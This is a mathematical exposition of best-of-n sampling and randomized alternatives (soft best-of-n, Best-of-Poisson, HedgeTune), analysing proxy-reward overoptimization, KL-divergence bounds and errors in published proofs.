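# Soft best-of-n, Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune: randomized alternatives to picking the top-scoring answer

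## Why the top-scoring answer can be the wrong one to pick

A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers to a prompt, and each run draws one of them, so repeated runs usually give different answers of uneven quality. Best-of-n sampling takes advantage of this variation by drawing n answers independently, scoring each one, and returning the one with the highest score. It requires more computation when the model is used, but no further training.

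The score usually comes from a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. In the standard definition, given in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), a higher number marks a preferable answer, which can mean one that people like better or, in mathematics and coding, one that is correct. Developers often train reward models on pairs of answers that someone has compared, so the number is an estimate learned from limited data. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes the proxy reward, which is the computable score used to choose an answer, from the true reward, which is the quality someone actually wants and can't usually be measured during selection. The language model that supplies the candidate answers is called the reference model.

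Take an invented pool of four answers:

| Answer | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| D | 0.93 | 0.35 |

Best-of-4 returns D, perhaps a fluent and confident reply built on a false premise. If the model had stopped after A, B and C, best-of-3 would have returned C, whose true reward is twice D's. The proxy is a decent guide to the first three answers but badly overrates D. Errors like this can happen by chance in a single pool, but picking the top-scoring answer makes them systematic.

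### The winner's curse

In an auction where every bidder estimates the value of the same object, the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated it. Economists call this the winner's curse, and *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes its counterpart in decision analysis. Suppose several answers are equally good and each score carries an independent error, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is unbiased on its own, but the highest of four overstates its answer's quality by 1.03 on average, and the highest of a hundred by about 2.5.

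Real answers also differ in quality, so a high score partly reflects a better answer. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much is real and how much is overstatement. The paper is about candidate changes to an AI system, but the same algebra applies to answers. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scores, h² the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κₙ the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. In expectation, the winner's score is σκₙ above the average, but its true reward is only h²σκₙ above. The remaining (1 − h²)σκₙ is overstatement.

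Both parts grow with n. Under these assumptions a larger pool brings more disappointment but still a better answer, so the winner's curse in its simplest form cannot explain why true reward would ever fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the same point about a proxy that equals the true reward plus independent normal noise. In their experiments, however, true reward rose, peaked and then fell as n grew, while the proxy reward kept rising. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, trained smaller proxies on its verdicts, and tracked both rewards for n up to 60,000. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a similar design with a judge of 70 billion parameters and found that the peak rises only slowly with more preference data, roughly with the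 square root of the logarithm of the number of training comparisons.

Whether true reward falls depends on how the proxy's errors behave among the very highest scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if errors are independent of quality and light-tailed (huge errors are vanishingly rare), strong optimization can still raise true reward without limit. With heavy-tailed errors, proxy reward can go arbitrarily high while true reward ends up about where it began.

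Heavy tails are not the only route. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, looked at questions with checkable answers, where best-of-n succeeds only if the best-scoring correct answer beats the best-scoring wrong one. Let correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers μ_w and σ_w. The top score among n normal draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). If μ_c exceeds μ_w, correct answers win more often in small pools. But if σ_w exceeds σ_c, the best wrong score grows faster, and it catches up near

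n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

With a gap of 1 between the means and 0.4 between the standard deviations, n*, which approximates where the two maxima cross and is not the exact best n, is about 23. Halving the second gap raises n* to about 270,000. A small change in the scores can therefore determine whether the decline appears at a practical pool size. When Yano and colleagues used trained reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, correct answers had the higher mean score and wrong answers often had the larger variance, the combination that produces a rise followed by a fall.

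The evidence outside this laboratory design is more mixed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the rise and fall in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) chose among candidate robot movements using a simulator with deliberate errors. In one task, placing a frying pan, going from 5 to 75 candidates raised the predicted reward of the chosen movements from 0.119 to 0.196, but their reward in an accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to −0.001. Averaged over all 60 test cases, though, the share of tasks completed safely rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75, compared with 49.8% with an accurate simulator. Imperfect scores therefore reduced the overall benefit and reversed it only in some tasks.

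### Reward against distance from the reference model

Since high scores become less trustworthy as selection gets stronger, it is useful to measure how strong the selection is. The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution π of chosen answers and the reference distribution π_ref:

KL(π‖π_ref) = average over y drawn from π of log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the reference model gives each of two answers half the time and a rule always returns the same one, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) write in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that keeping the divergence small is useful because a model that stays close to its reference largely keeps the abilities it had.

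Many alignment methods accordingly try to maximize reward minus a penalty for distance:

average of r(y) under π − (1/β) · KL(π‖π_ref).

Here r is the reward and β > 0 sets how cheap distance is. The best possible π has a closed form, the tilted distribution:

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(β r(y)) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(β r) under π_ref.

Substituting this formula into the objective gives (log Z)/β − KL(π‖π_β)/β. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_β, so π_β maximizes the objective. At β = 2, the tilt multiplies the odds of an answer over one that scores 0.5 lower by e, or about 2.7.

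Here, β is always an inverse temperature. At β = 0 the reward has no influence, and as β grows, the probability concentrates on the highest scores. Khalaf and colleagues write λ for the same quantity, but in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Mayrink Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025), λ is a temperature, equal to 1/β. Beirami and colleagues use β for that temperature.

A language model cannot generate text directly from this formula because it writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose the next token with the tilted probabilities, it would need, for each candidate token, the average of exp(β r) over every way the reference model might finish the answer. The number of possible continuations grows exponentially with the remaining length. *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026) notes that exact averages for partial answers would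 make sampling fast, but that computing them is typically intractable.

Rejection sampling is one exact alternative that works on whole answers. It draws an answer from the reference model, accepts it with probability proportional to exp(β r), and otherwise tries again. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that its running time scales with the largest factor by which the tilt raises any answer's probability, and that this factor can be exponential in the answer's length. This is why approximate methods that use only a limited pool of scored answers are appealing.

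### The proxy quantile

Raw scores have arbitrary units, so general results are easier to state using an answer's proxy quantile u, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score lower. An answer with u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the model's answers. If no two answers tie, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for a random answer from the reference model.

Best-of-n then reduces to taking the largest of n uniform numbers. The largest is below u only if all n are, which happens with probability uⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the chosen quantile, n·u^(n−1), and two quantities follow:

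- The mean is the integral of u · n·u^(n−1) from 0 to 1, which equals n/(n + 1).
- The KL divergence is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)), that is, log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Under best-of-n the average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence thus grows only logarithmically with the number of draws, and even the 60,000 draws of Gao and colleagues correspond to about 10 nats. They found that true reward under best-of-n follows d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the divergence and a and b are fitted constants. True reward therefore peaks at d = a/(2b).

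The KL formula is only an upper bound for a real language model, whose possible answers are discrete. Beirami and colleagues proved this and gave a simple example where the bound is far off, in which a model answers 0 or 1 with equal probability and 1 earns the higher reward. When n is large, best-of-n almost always returns 1, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, but the formula gives more than 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely single answer is much smaller than 1. Long free-form answers often meet that condition, but answers to yes-or-no questions do not.

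Quantiles also make the rise and fall easy to calculate. Suppose answers at proxy quantile u have an average true reward of u − u¹⁶. This invented curve rises until u is about 0.83, then falls to zero at u = 1. Under best-of-n, the average of uᵏ is n/(n + k), so the expected true reward is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 16).

| n | Mean proxy quantile | KL (nats) | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.44 |
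| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 3.17 | 0.18 |

Four draws are the optimum. Sixteen cost four times as much and do no better than taking the first answer that comes.

Converting scores to quantiles doesn't affect best-of-n, which depends only on the order of the scores. Tilting also depends on the gaps between scores, so tilting raw scores and tilting quantiles at the same β give different distributions. The conversion also changes the number of draws needed for exact sampling. If the reward is the quantile u, rejection sampling needs β/(1 − e^(−β)) draws on average, which is only about ten at β = 10. But finding the quantile of every draw requires the score distribution for that prompt, and any single request may take far longer than the average.

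Best-of-n always returns the answer with the highest proxy reward among the n it draws. Soft best-of-n instead chooses among the n answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(β × proxy reward). Best-of-Poisson still returns the top-scoring answer but randomizes the number of answers it draws, which is one plus a Poisson-distributed number with mean μ. With each method, someone has to decide how strong the selection should be by setting n, β or μ. The best setting could be read from the table above because the true-reward curve was given. HedgeTune, a procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, estimates the best setting from a calibration set of answers that have both proxy and true rewards.

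## Soft best-of-n when the score is exact

If the proxy reward equals the true reward, a higher score always means a better answer. The ideal target is then the tilted distribution, which has the highest reward of any distribution equally far from the reference model. Soft best-of-n approximates it with a limited pool of answers. The main results of *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, which introduced the rule, concern how many draws a good approximation needs.

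### The selection rule

The algorithm has three steps. It draws n answers Y₁, …, Yₙ independently from the reference model, computes their rewards, and returns answer i with probability

exp(β r(Yᵢ)) / [exp(β r(Y₁)) + … + exp(β r(Yₙ))].

For a pool of four answers with the proxy rewards used earlier, three values of β give these selection probabilities:

| Answer | Reward | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 20 |
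|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 21.2% | 8.8% | 0.05% |
| B | 0.62 | 22.8% | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| C | 0.71 | 24.9% | 19.6% | 1.2% |
| D | 0.93 | 31.1% | 59.0% | 98.5% |

A uniform choice would get an average reward of 0.70. The soft choice averages 0.72 at β = 1, 0.81 at β = 5 and 0.93 at β = 20, where it is almost the same as best-of-4. Only the gaps between rewards matter, so adding a constant to every reward does not affect the choice, while doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. A value of β therefore means little until someone fixes the scale of the rewards. The paper's numerical bounds assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

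In an appendix to *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) describe a second way to make the same choice. It adds random noise to each score and returns the answer with the largest r(Yᵢ) + Gᵢ/β. Each Gᵢ must follow the Gumbel distribution and can be computed as −log(−log U) from a uniform random number U.

This works because the answer with the highest noisy score is also the one with the shortest waiting time, where answer i's waiting time is Tᵢ = −log(Uᵢ)/exp(β r(Yᵢ)). The two match because −log Tᵢ = β r(Yᵢ) + Gᵢ, so a shorter waiting time means a higher noisy score. Each Tᵢ follows an exponential distribution with rate exp(β r(Yᵢ)), and the probability that it is the shortest is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is exactly the soft best-of-n probability.

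The noise Gᵢ/β has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β. At β = 5 this is 0.26, a little more than the gap of 0.22 between C and D, so C often overtakes D. At β = 20 the standard deviation is only 0.06, so C rarely overtakes D.

In a later version of the same paper, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) also derive the rule from an optimization problem. Among all ways of choosing from a given pool, the soft choice maximizes the average reward plus 1/β times the entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. Without the entropy term, the best choice is the top-scoring answer.

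### An older statistical method

Soft best-of-n is a case of sampling-importance-resampling, a procedure statisticians have long used. *Improved Sampling-Importance Resampling and Reduced Bias Importance Sampling* (Skare, Bølviken and Holden, 2003) describes drawing a sample from a convenient proposal distribution q, then drawing a smaller sample from the first with probabilities proportional to π/q, where π is the target distribution. If q is the reference model and π is the tilted distribution, this ratio is exp(β r(y))/Z. The constant Z is the same for every answer and cancels, which leaves the weights soft best-of-n uses to draw its final sample of one.

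*Independent Resampling Sequential Monte Carlo Algorithms* (2016), which credits the classical scheme to Rubin, notes that drawing many times from one pool can select the same item repeatedly, which reduces diversity. Someone who wants ten independent answers from soft best-of-n therefore needs to draw each one from a separate pool.

The older literature also studies self-normalized importance sampling, which estimates the average of some quantity f under the tilted distribution. It takes a weighted average of f over the pool, weighting each answer by the probability that soft best-of-n would select it. The expected value of this estimate is therefore the average of f for an answer that soft best-of-n returns, so known results about the estimator's bias also describe how far soft best-of-n is from its target.

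### The distribution of the returned answer

An answer y has weight w(y) = exp(β r(y)), and E denotes an average over random draws Y from the reference model. The normalizing constant of the tilted distribution is then Z = E[w(Y)]. Let pₙ(y) be the probability that soft best-of-n returns y.

For the rule to return y from the first position, the first draw must be y, which has probability π_ref(y), and the rule must then select it over the other n − 1 draws. All n positions contribute equally, so

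pₙ(y) = π_ref(y) · w(y) · E[n / (w(y) + w(Y₂) + … + w(Yₙ))].

This is the paper's Lemma 1. The tilted probability is π_ref(y) · w(y)/Z, so the two formulas differ only in the last factor, where soft best-of-n has the average weight in the pool instead of Z. Because y is itself in the pool, a large w(y) raises that average and lowers y's probability relative to the tilted distribution. With a finite pool, soft best-of-n therefore gives the highest-reward answers less probability than the tilted distribution does.

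Suppose the reference model gives two answers with equal probability, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, and let β = log 3, or about 1.1. The weights are 3 and 1, so the tilted distribution returns the better answer 75% of the time. With n = 2, a quarter of pools contain only the better answer. Half contain one of each, and from these the rule picks the better one with probability 3/4. Soft best-of-n therefore returns the better answer with probability 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 62.5%.

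The bound on the KL divergence takes three more steps.

1. The average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average (a case of Jensen's inequality). Applied to Lemma 1, this gives pₙ(y)/π_β(y) ≥ 1/[1 + (w(y)/Z − 1)/n].
2. KL(π_β‖pₙ) is the average of log[π_β(y)/pₙ(y)] under the tilted distribution. It is therefore at most the average of log[1 + (w(y)/Z − 1)/n]. Since the logarithm is concave, moving the average inside it can only raise the value. Under the tilted distribution, w/Z averages E[w²]/Z², which equals 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the weights under the reference model divided by their mean. Hence KL(π_β‖pₙ) ≤ log(1 + CV²/n).
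3. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, weights lie between 1 and e^β. The variance of any such quantity with mean Z is at most (e^β − Z)(Z − 1). Dividing by Z² and choosing the worst possible Z gives CV² ≤ (e^β − 1)²/(4e^β), which equals sinh²(β/2).

Since log(1 + x) ≤ x, the result is

KL(π_β‖pₙ) ≤ (1/n) · sinh²(β/2).

Huggins and Roy (2015), in *Sequential Monte Carlo as Approximate Sampling*, had already obtained essentially the same CV² bound as a special case. They studied algorithms that weight and resample over many steps, and soft best-of-n corresponds to a single step.

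### How many draws a given β needs

With n = 100 and a tolerance of 0.1 nats, the bound requires sinh²(β/2) ≤ 10, so β can be at most about 3.7. At β = 10, sinh²(β/2) is about 5,500, and meeting the same tolerance takes about 55,000 draws. For large β the constant is close to e^β/4, so raising β by 1 multiplies the required number of draws by about 2.7. As β goes to infinity, soft best-of-n becomes best-of-n and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

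The constant reaches its worst-case value, sinh²(β/2), when every reward is either 0 or 1 and the reference model gives a reward-1 answer with probability 1/(1 + e^β). The tilted distribution then gives reward-1 answers half of its probability. At β = 10, the reference model produces one about once in 22,000 draws, so fewer than 0.5% of pools of 100 contain any. Soft best-of-100 can only choose from its pool, so it returns a reward-1 answer less than 0.5% of the time instead of 50%, and its divergence from the target is at least 2 nats.

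Rewards spread evenly over the range are far easier. If the reward is the quantile u, the integrals give

CV² = (β/2) · coth(β/2) − 1.

At β = 10 this is about 4, compared with 5,500 in the worst case, and 100 draws bring the bound down to 0.04 nats. The required pool grows roughly in proportion to β, rather than exponentially as in the worst case. Aminian and colleagues assume rewards of this kind in the 2026 version of their paper. Tilting by raw scores gives a different target, which may still require a much larger pool.

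The paper also bounds the loss in reward. Let M = e^β/Z − 1. No weight exceeds e^β, so the first step of the derivation above implies that pₙ(y) is at least n/(n + M) times π_β(y) for every answer. When rewards are never negative, average reward therefore falls short of its value under the tilted distribution by a fraction of at most M/(M + n). At β = 3.7 and n = 100, this bound is 28% if only the range of the rewards is known, but 2.7% if they are uniformly distributed. For rewards with no upper limit but with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the paper gives a bound that shrinks more slowly, like 1/√n.

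To compare the soft rule with ordinary best-of-n, the paper uses a reference model with only three possible answers. Their probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The following figures can be worked out directly from that setup:

| Rule | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer | Mean reward | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-5 | 24% | 54% | 23% | 0.28 | 0.60 |
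| Tilted, β ≈ 3.4 | 41% | 18% | 41% | 0.37 | 0.60 |

Best-of-5 moves as far from the reference model as the tilted distribution but gets a quarter less reward. It uses only the ranking of the answers, so it shifts a lot of probability from the worst answer to the middle one, which is barely better. In the paper's plot, best-of-n comes close to the best achievable trade-off between reward and divergence only at around n = 50. Soft best-of-n stays close to that trade-off at every n, provided β isn't too large for the pool.

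That proviso limits how much reward the soft rule can reach with few draws. The tilted distribution in the table returns the best answer 41% of the time, but a pool of ten contains that answer only 40% of the time, so any selection rule needs at least 11 draws to match the distribution. With five draws, soft best-of-n can follow only the lower part of the curve, and its average reward cannot exceed the 0.28 that best-of-5 gets from the same pool.

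### Whole answers or one piece at a time

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* studies the separate problem of long answers in a simple model. An answer consists of m symbols drawn independently, and its reward is the average of the symbols' rewards. Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, tilting whole answers at inverse temperature β gives the same distribution as tilting each symbol separately at β/m, so the choice between them would not matter if sampling were perfect.

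With a limited number of draws, selecting each symbol separately can raise the reward much more than selecting among whole answers. The average reward per symbol in a long answer is usually close to its mean μ, so whole answers in a pool all score about the same. The paper shows that ordinary best-of-n on whole answers of m symbols is unlikely to gain more than about √(log n/(2m)) over μ. A gain of 0.2 therefore needs at least about e⁸, or 3,000, complete answers when m = 100, and about e⁴⁰ when m = 500. Suppose instead that each symbol has reward 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the designer draws n candidates for each position and keeps the best. The expected reward is then 1 − 0.5ⁿ, so two candidates per position raise it from 0.5 to 0.75, whatever the answer's length.

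The paper extends this contrast to soft best-of-n, but its formula is wrong. It bounds the divergence for whole answers by log(1 + (CV²)ᵐ/n), where CV now refers to the weight of a single symbol. The proof mistakenly replaces (1 + CV²)ᵐ − 1 with (CV²)ᵐ. For example, if an answer has m = 20 symbols, each with a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the tilt is 1 per symbol, then CV² is 0.21 and the formula gives a bound of practically zero even for n = 1. But with n = 1 the rule returns the reference model's answer, and the true divergence is 2.2 nats.

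The paper's conclusion, that the required pool grows exponentially with length, is still right, and it follows from a simpler argument. The rule can return an answer only if the pool contains it, so pₙ(y) is at most n · π_ref(y), and therefore

KL(π_β‖pₙ) ≥ KL(π_β‖π_ref) − log n.

In the same example, the tilted distribution is 0.111 nats per symbol away from the reference model, or 11.1 nats for 100 symbols. Getting within 0.1 nats of the tilted distribution requires sampling at least 60,000 whole answers, or six million symbols. If the designer makes the soft choice separately at each position, the CV² bound guarantees the same overall accuracy with 214 draws per position, or about 21,000 symbols in all.

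The paper acknowledges that this model is unrealistic. The words of a real answer depend on one another, and few rewards are simple averages over its parts. Choosing piece by piece also requires a reward model that can score unfinished answers, and running it at every step may take a lot of compute. The closest practical counterparts are process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning.

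### The actual rate of convergence

Beyond its upper bound, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* makes the stronger claim that no rate better than 1/n is possible in general. It supports this with a lower-bound theorem and a two-answer example in which the divergence supposedly equals CV²/n to leading order. The earlier example, with two equally likely answers weighted 3 to 1, is a case of this two-answer example with CV² = 0.25, and it is small enough to check by listing every possible pool.

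| n | Chance of returning the better answer | Exact KL (nats) | Upper bound, log(1 + 0.25/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.131 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.035 | 0.118 |
| 4 | 0.694 | 0.0077 | 0.061 |
| 8 | 0.724 | 0.0017 | 0.031 |

The upper bound holds in every row, but it only halves each time n doubles, while the exact divergence falls by a factor of about four, or roughly as 1/n². At n = 8, the supposed leading term, 0.25/n, is about 18 times too large.

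In the two-answer calculation, the paper approximates the two probabilities separately and mistakenly drops a term of order 1/n, treating it as order 1/n², so the approximate probabilities don't add up to 1. For the example at n = 8, they are 0.706 and 0.267, and the missing 0.027 produces the spurious 1/n term in the divergence. When the dropped term is restored, the 1/n contributions cancel.

The lower-bound theorem concerns total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of answers. Under the theorem, this distance is at least a constant divided by √(n − 1). The KL divergence is at least twice the square of the distance (Pinsker's inequality), so it would then have a lower bound of order 1/n. But the proof replaces a quantity greater than 1 with one smaller than 1 and arrives at pₙ(y) < π_β(y) for every answer y, which is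 impossible because both sets of probabilities sum to 1.

The theorem also conflicts with the paper's own result on rewards. If pₙ(y) is at least n/(n + M) times π_β(y) for every answer, the total variation distance is at most M/(n + M), which falls like 1/n and so eventually drops below any fixed multiple of 1/√n. Huggins and Roy published the same upper bound, up to a smaller correction term, a decade earlier.

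Classical work on bias is consistent with this. *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis-Hastings with an unbounded weight function* (2024) describes the large-sample bias of self-normalized importance sampling as well known. *BR-SNIS* (2022), which reduces the bias by repeating the resampling step, proves bounds on the bias of order 1/(N − 1), where N is the pool size. Some papers bound the KL divergence by a constant over N, including *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (2019), which measures the divergence in the opposite direction. These are upper bounds, so they don't rule out the divergence shrinking faster.

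An error of order 1/n in the probabilities becomes an error of order 1/n² in the KL divergence because the errors sum to zero. Where soft best-of-n gives one answer too little probability, it gives others too much, and to first order these cancel in the divergence, leaving only the squares. Expanding Lemma 1 for large n, with bounded rewards and β held fixed, gives

KL(π_β‖pₙ) ≈ V/(2n²),

where V is the variance of w/Z under the tilted distribution. In the two-answer example V is 0.1875, so the formula predicts 0.0015 at n = 8, close to the exact 0.0017. The claim that 1/n is the best possible rate is therefore false. Unless all the weights are equal, the true rate in this setting is 1/n². The workshop version of Aminian and colleagues' paper restates only the upper bound, in a slightly looser form, and this remains valid.

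The published bound can greatly overstate the pool size needed. In the two-answer example, it requires 250 draws to bring the divergence below 0.001 nats, but about 11 are enough. An even smaller pool may be enough, since Skare and colleagues found that a simple adjustment to the resampling probabilities speeds up convergence, including in small samples. But the faster rate applies only once the pool is large enough to contain the answers that the tilt favours, so the required pool size still grows exponentially with β when those answers are rare.

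## Best-of-Poisson and its distance from the optimum

Soft best-of-n has two settings, n and β, and its pool size n limits the reward it can reach. Khalaf and colleagues proposed Best-of-Poisson, whose single setting covers the whole range from no selection to very strong selection.

### The algorithm and its distribution

The user fixes a number μ > 0. For each prompt, Best-of-Poisson draws a count K from the Poisson distribution with mean μ, so K = k has probability e^(−μ)μᵏ/k!. It samples K + 1 answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest proxy reward.

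The extra answer ensures there is something to return when the Poisson count is zero. A zero count has probability e^(−μ), which is 37% at μ = 1 and 1.8% at μ = 4.

Khalaf and colleagues work with proxy quantiles and assume that no scores tie. The properties of the returned quantile follow in four steps.

1. **Distribution function.** The returned quantile is at most u only if every answer in the pool is. The guaranteed answer meets this condition with probability u and the K others with probability uᴷ. Averaging uᴷ over the Poisson distribution gives e^(−μ) times the sum of (μu)ᵏ/k!, which is e^(−μ(1−u)). Hence F(u) = u · exp(−μ(1 − u)).

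2. **Density.** Differentiating F gives q(u) = (1 + μu) · exp(−μ(1 − u)).

3. **Mean.** The mean of a quantity between 0 and 1 is 1 minus the integral of its distribution function. The integral of u · exp(−μ(1 − u)) is 1/μ − (1 − e^(−μ))/μ², so the mean quantile is 1 − 1/μ + (1 − e^(−μ))/μ².

4. **KL divergence.** The reference density is 1, so the divergence is the average of log q(u), which is the average of log(1 + μu) minus μ times (1 − mean). By step 3, the second part equals −1 + (1 − e^(−μ))/μ. For the first part, the substitution t = 1 + μu turns the average into e^(−μ−1)/μ times the integral of t·eᵗ·log t from 1 to μ + 1. Integration by parts gives the antiderivative (t − 1)eᵗ log t − eᵗ + Ei(t), where Ei is the exponential integral, a standard function whose derivative is eᵗ/t. After the limits go in, the terms in (1 − e^(−μ))/μ cancel, leaving

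KL = log(μ + 1) − 1 + e^(−μ−1) · [Ei(μ + 1) − Ei(1)]/μ.

The paper gives an incorrect antiderivative, but its final formula is correct. As with best-of-n, the formula is an upper bound for a real language model, because many values of u correspond to the same discrete answer and merging them cannot increase the divergence.

At μ = 4, the mean quantile is 0.811. The first two terms of the KL formula sum to 0.6094 and the last is 0.0645, for a total of 0.6739 nats.

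### Why the density resembles the tilt

When the reward is the quantile u itself, the tilted distribution has density β · exp(−β(1 − u))/(1 − e^(−β)), so its log density is a straight line in u with slope β. For Best-of-Poisson, the slope of the log density is μ + μ/(1 + μu), which changes little over the range where most returned answers fall. At μ = 4, the slope is 8 at u = 0, 5.3 at u = 0.5 and 4.8 at u = 1, and only 7% of returned answers come from the lower half. The tilted distribution with the same mean quantile has a slope of about 5.14.

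Best-of-n has a log density with slope (n − 1)/u, which varies more. To match the same mean it needs n ≈ 4.3, treating n as continuous, and the slope then falls from 6.6 at u = 0.5 to 3.3 at the top. The densities compare as follows:

| Proxy quantile u | Best-of-n, n ≈ 4.3 | Best-of-Poisson, μ = 4 | Tilted, β ≈ 5.14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
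| 0.75 | 1.66 | 1.47 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 4.30 | 5.00 | 5.17 |

Compared with the tilt, best-of-n returns too few answers from either end of the score range and too many from around u = 0.75. A random pool size corrects both errors, because an occasional very small pool yields more low-scoring answers and an occasional large one yields more from the very top.

The remaining difference from the tilt comes entirely from the extra answer. If the algorithm instead redraws the count until it is positive and samples exactly that many answers, the distribution function becomes (e^(μu) − 1)/(e^μ − 1), which is exactly the tilted distribution with β = μ. Redrawing takes almost no compute because it happens before the model generates any answers. The average number of answers is then β/(1 − e^(−β)), the same as for rejection sampling. But rejection sampling requires the quantile of each answer, while this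 rule only requires knowing which answer in the pool scores highest.

### The size of the gap

Khalaf and colleagues measure how far Best-of-Poisson is from optimal by choosing β so that the tilt has the same mean quantile as Best-of-Poisson, then subtracting the tilt's KL divergence from Best-of-Poisson's. The tilt has mean 1/(1 − e^(−β)) − 1/β, and its divergence is β times this mean minus log[(e^β − 1)/β]. At a mean of 0.811, the tilt's divergence is 0.6733 nats, 0.0006 less than Best-of-Poisson's.

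The paper states that the gap never exceeds 7 × 10⁻³ nats. Evaluating its formula gives much smaller gaps. The last column shows the corresponding gap for best-of-n, again with n treated as continuous.

| μ | Mean quantile | Best-of-Poisson minus tilt (nats) | Best-of-n minus tilt (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.00012 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.716 | 0.00047 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.772 | 0.00066 | 0.022 |
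| 4 | 0.811 | 0.00064 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.910 | 0.00008 | 0.005 |

The gap peaks at about 0.00067 near μ = 3.5, so the published bound is about ten times too large. The bound would be almost exact with 10⁻⁴ in place of 10⁻³. For large μ the gap shrinks like 1/(2μ⁴), which is below 10⁻¹⁰ at μ = 300. These values agree with a plot in the first version of the paper, where Khalaf and colleagues show the gap on a logarithmic axis labelled from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻³.

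The gap also has a more direct meaning. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares best-of-n with the tilted distribution by expanding the divergence between them, and the same expansion works for any selection rule π:

KL(π‖π_β) = KL(π‖π_ref) − β · (average reward under π) + log Z.

If π and the tilt have the same average reward, the last two terms add up to −KL(π_β‖π_ref). The gap in the table is therefore the KL divergence of the selection rule from the tilted distribution. Best-of-Poisson at μ = 4 has a divergence of 0.00064, so by Pinsker's inequality the probability it gives any set of answers differs from the matching tilt's by at most 1.8 percentage points. For best-of-n, the limit is 9.5 points.

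Soft best-of-n needs a larger pool to get this close. If it uses quantiles as rewards and keeps β at 5.14, the large-pool approximation from the previous section gives a divergence of about 1.1/n². It therefore needs around 40 draws to reach 0.00064 nats, while Best-of-Poisson needs five on average. Raising β would partly compensate for a smaller pool, but β and n would then have to be set together.

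### Best-of-n is already close

Best-of-Poisson does well in these comparisons, but best-of-n is already close to the tilt, which leaves little to improve. The gap between best-of-n and the tilt is largest between n = 2 and n = 3, at about 0.024 nats, and is 0.015 nats at n = 5.

Best-of-n has mean quantile n/(n + 1). For larger n, the tilt reaches the same mean at β ≈ n + 1, where its divergence is about log(n + 1) − 1. Subtracting this from the best-of-n divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, leaves a gap of 1/n − log(1 + 1/n), or roughly 1/(2n²). The gap is about 0.005 nats at n = 10 and 0.00005 nats at n = 100.

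The gain is just as small when measured in quantiles. Beirami and colleagues show that a rule's mean quantile, with ties counted as half, equals its win rate, the probability that its answer scores higher than a fresh answer from the reference model. If the tilt used the same 0.691 nats at which best-of-n wins 81.1% of the time, it would win 81.5% of the time.

Beirami and colleagues had already found that best-of-n is almost optimal by this measure when each answer is improbable. In their plot for a model with only three possible answers, the best-of-n curve also nearly coincided with the optimum.

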